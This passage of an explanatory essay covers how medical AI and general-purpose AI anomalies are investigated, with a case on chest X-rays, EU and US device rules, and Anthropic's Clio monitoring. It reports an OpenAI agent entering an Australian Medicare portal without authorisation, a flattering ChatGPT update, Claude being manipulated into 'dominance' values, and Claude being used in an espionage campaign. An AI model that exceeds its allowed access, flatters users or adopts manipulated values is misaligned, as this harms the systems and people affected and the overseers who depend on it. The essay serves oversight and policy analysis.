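She first checks other images from the same scanner for signs of an artefact, and they are normal. A second radiologist then reads the X-ray without seeing the first report. Two people looking at one faulty file can make the same mistake, so the man also has a CT scan on a different machine, just as NASA needed a ground station to confirm its satellite readings. The scan shows many small nodules in the upper lungs.

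Next she searches for similar cases. The software keeps a short numerical description of every X-ray, flagged or not, and she uses these to retrieve the 50 closest matches from the past year. Four show the same pattern. The detector had flagged none of them, and the software had labelled three as pneumonia and one as normal. A nurse telephones the patients and learns that all five men cut artificial stone for kitchen worktops, three of them at the same firm. They have silicosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by stone dust. Doctors have long known of the disease, but the software's training data did not include it.

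The radiologist reports the result to the five men's doctors, who can correct the diagnoses, and to the workplace health authority, which can check the men's coworkers. She also tells the colleague who read the first X-ray and the software's manufacturer, which can use the five images as its first confirmed examples of the class.

This example is invented, but most successful investigations would probably end similarly, with a known condition that the model had never seen. If nobody had found an explanation, the right outcome to record would have been "unexplained", so that a later search could find the case. In the Anhui pilot, nobody entered the unexplained pneumonia in the national system, so a later search there would miss it.

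A first look takes 30 minutes per flag, or about an hour a day. A case that needs a CT scan and phone calls takes much longer, so the radiologist should be free to close most flags early.

### The case for plain rejection

Many inputs don't need a human investigator. If a file is corrupt or someone has uploaded an unrelated picture, the model should reject it immediately and ask for another, ideally while the patient is still there. Known artefacts don't need investigating each time either. The first photograph with a green cast may lead a reviewer to a faulty phone camera, but the reviewer will learn nothing new from hundreds more like it.

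A public service also has to protect its reviewers from deliberate flooding. Sending a strange picture takes almost no effort, but reviewing one takes about five minutes, so a thousand junk pictures a day would take about 83 hours to review. Limiting how many flags each account can add to the queue keeps most of the reviewers' time for everyone else.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because unusual cases are often the easiest to trace to a person. A record of a very rare condition may identify the patient if it also gives the town and the week. European data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only for specified purposes and no longer than necessary for them, with extra protection for health data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, gives more organisations a legal basis for using sensitive data to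 detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary. That basis does not cover searching for new diseases, so a hospital would need another, such as patient care, public health or research.

Finally, some findings would help nobody. If a scan shows a harmless variation in anatomy, an investigation may cause worry and further tests without changing anyone's treatment. V in the earlier rule for choosing flags is then close to zero, so even a review that takes very few resources isn't worthwhile.

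| Input | Immediate response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt file or irrelevant picture | Reject and ask for another | Count it |
| Known artefact | Reject and retake the image | Count it, and check the equipment if the count rises |
| Valid image that could show either of two known conditions | Defer | Usually nothing more |
| Valid image unlike the training data | Defer | Investigate |
| Flags above one account's limit | Defer if a patient needs an answer, otherwise reject | Count them and keep a sample |

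### What to keep from rejected inputs

A system can reject an input and still keep a record of it. The simplest record is a daily count of rejections for each clinic and each reason. If a clinic normally has 20 rejections a day, random variation will usually keep the count between about 11 and 29, so a day with 60 needs an explanation. These counts contain very little personal information, but finding out whether the cause is a broken camera or an outbreak requires looking at some of the images.

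Suppose the whole service rejects 3,000 photographs a day and keeps a random 1% for review. One person could look through those 30 in about half an hour. But if five of each day's 3,000 showed a new condition, the sample would include one roughly every 20 days. Detection would be slow, and far too slow for a contagious disease.

Keeping every rejected photograph for six months would let the team look back through them as soon as a count jumped. At 5 megabytes each, the photographs would take up about 2.7 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since the service would hold about 540,000 photographs of people's skin that could embarrass them if stolen, and nearly all would be useless to an investigator. A reasonable compromise is to keep everything briefly with very restricted access, then delete all but the sample and the counts.

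The short period should still be longer than it usually takes someone to become suspicious. NASA's team first saw its low ozone readings eight months after the satellite took them. A company that deleted its records after 30 days would have lost the evidence in the Medicare case described below.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. A political agreement in May 2026 settled that such devices fall under both the AI Act and existing medical device rules, according to *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

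The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

| Duty | What it requires | Application date for medical AI |
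|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A design that lets the people overseeing the system notice and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance | 2 August 2028 |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Automatic records of the system's operation, normally kept for at least six months | 2 August 2028 |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | A plan for collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's life | 2 August 2026, with little effect so far |
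| Serious-incident reporting (Article 73) | A report to the authorities, normally within 15 days | 2 August 2026, with little effect so far |

High-risk systems outside regulated products, such as those used in hiring, have an earlier date of 2 December 2027 for the postponed duties.

Articles 72 and 73, in the last two rows, formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 because the postponement does not mention them. But both cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines these was postponed. On a plain reading, neither has much practical effect on medical AI until August 2028. Developers are still waiting for guidance on monitoring plans, which the European Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

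If the chest X-ray software is on sale before August 2028, the Act will apply to it only after its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new copies of the unchanged version. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Even these dates may not apply to medical devices. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that a separate reform of the device rules could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in more testing. The negotiations were still under way in September.

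The Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021 and matters more for now. It requires manufacturers to monitor their devices actively and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Serious incidents include near misses, where a malfunction might have led to death or serious harm, whereas the AI Act's definition requires actual harm. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks.

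In the silicosis example, the four incorrect labels might count as a serious incident if they could have delayed treatment enough to cause serious harm. The flagged X-ray probably would not count, because the software withheld its answer as designed, even though nobody would have found the four errors without that X-ray.

### American device rules

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries but are not required to report malfunctions. A hospital that found the four mislabelled X-rays would therefore not be legally required to report them if nobody had been seriously hurt.

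Manufacturers must also evaluate complaints about their devices and record a reason if they decide not to investigate one. This is the closest American rule to a duty to investigate before harm occurs. But it applies only when someone complains, and a radiologist who sees the software abstain on a strange image has no obvious reason to complain.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering further rules. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on monitoring after sale, among other topics (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency also plans to prioritize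 guidance on AI in the 2027 fiscal year. FDA guidance generally does not bind companies, though most follow it.

Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central system for tracking how they perform in use. The agency has now awarded a contract to build one. If it collects only accuracy figures, it will have the same gap as the reporting rules, because a device can be accurate on average and still repeatedly mislabel one rare disease.

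None of these European or American rules requires anyone to investigate an input just because it is unlike the training data. Article 14 comes closest, but it requires only that people be able to notice anomalies. A manufacturer could satisfy it with a warning on the screen, and nobody would have to ask whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. Manufacturers could choose to include novel inputs in their monitoring plans, and the Commission could sensibly recommend this in its guidance.

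### Unforeseen uses of general-purpose AI

A general-purpose model has no list of 26 conditions that defines its expected inputs. Almost every conversation with a chatbot is new in some respect, and a dangerous request can be written in ordinary language. Developers therefore look for unusual patterns across many conversations, as well as scoring each one.

Anthropic introduced the best-known tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. The company's model, Claude, first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones together, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Finally, Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse without deciding in advance what to look for.

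Anthropic staff used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation clearly broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts did. Clio also revealed false alarms in Anthropic's other safety systems, which had sometimes flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons as signs of violence.

To protect privacy, Clio hides any group with too few users. This is a serious limitation for escalation, because anything new first appears as a single case. If the minimum were 50 users, staff would not see a harmful new use until it had reached 50 people. A developer that uses only grouped summaries cannot start from one odd case and search for similar ones, as a hospital can with an X-ray. Such a developer also needs user reports and direct checks for the most severe harms.

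In February 2025, Anthropic described a related method for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating a computer. A model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can notice activity such as a click farm, where each click on an advertisement looks harmless on its own.

*Values in the Wild* (2025) gives an example of what these searches bring to human attention. Anthropic researchers examined about 700,000 conversations for the values that Claude expressed. A few small groups of conversations stood out because Claude had expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", contrary to its training. The researchers concluded that users had probably manipulated the model into this behaviour. This finding was a useful by-product of a study meant to describe ordinary use.

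In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a spying campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Over ten days Anthropic's investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, closed accounts, and notified victims and the authorities.

A later study, from January 2026, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that about one in 1,300 could severely distort the user's view of reality. The researchers had defined this harm beforehand, so the study measured how common it was.

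OpenAI had a failure of a different kind in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automatic evaluations and a trial with users looked good, so the company released the update anyway, then began withdrawing it three days later. Testers had noticed the anomaly before any harm occurred, but OpenAI gave their vague concern less weight than the favourable numbers. It later said it would allow such concerns to block a release.

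All these accounts come from the developers, who choose what to publish, and none gives the share of unforeseen problems that the searches missed. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which gained the power to enforce this a year later.

### The Medicare portal

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how much time can pass between an AI system's misconduct and a warning to those affected. The company had assigned an agent to research medical spending. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the Australian government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the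 events from documents the government released in November.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
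| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the delay before the email at 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

The breach went undetected for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after a separate incident in July involving the company Hugging Face. The review was possible only because OpenAI had kept its records. Still, when an agent enters a government system without permission, a person should learn of it the same day.

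The next 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI's security team knew by then. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia didn't know about the weakness and so couldn't repair it, which meant anyone else who found it during those weeks could have used it.

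OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data. This was reassuring but could have followed a shorter first warning. The AI Act takes this approach to serious incidents by allowing a company to send an incomplete report first and a full one later. (Its 15-day deadline did not apply here, but OpenAI took about twice as long.)

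OpenAI lost more time by writing to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before they saw the message. The British scientists' 1983 letter about low ozone similarly went to the wrong NASA centre. Services Australia was also slow to follow up. According to Bot Mutiny, it first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the original email had offered a briefing.

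Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September in New York. He criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*) and complained about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised the following week. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. After the apology, Albanese said the company had been constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach became public (Xinhua, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*).

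Slow notice also occurs outside AI companies. Services Australia reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to an audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The comparison with OpenAI's 29 days is loose, because those breaches involved personal information and the agency was reporting to a regulator. But the audit suggests that organisations of many kinds put off giving notice until they understand what happened.

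A separate deadline for warning outsiders would help. In the hospital example, the radiologist has 14 days to explain a strange X-ray, but if she finds early on that a scanner is producing false images, she should send a same-day warning to the other hospitals that use it. OpenAI could similarly have told Services Australia in August that an agent had entered its portal, then sent the full account in September.
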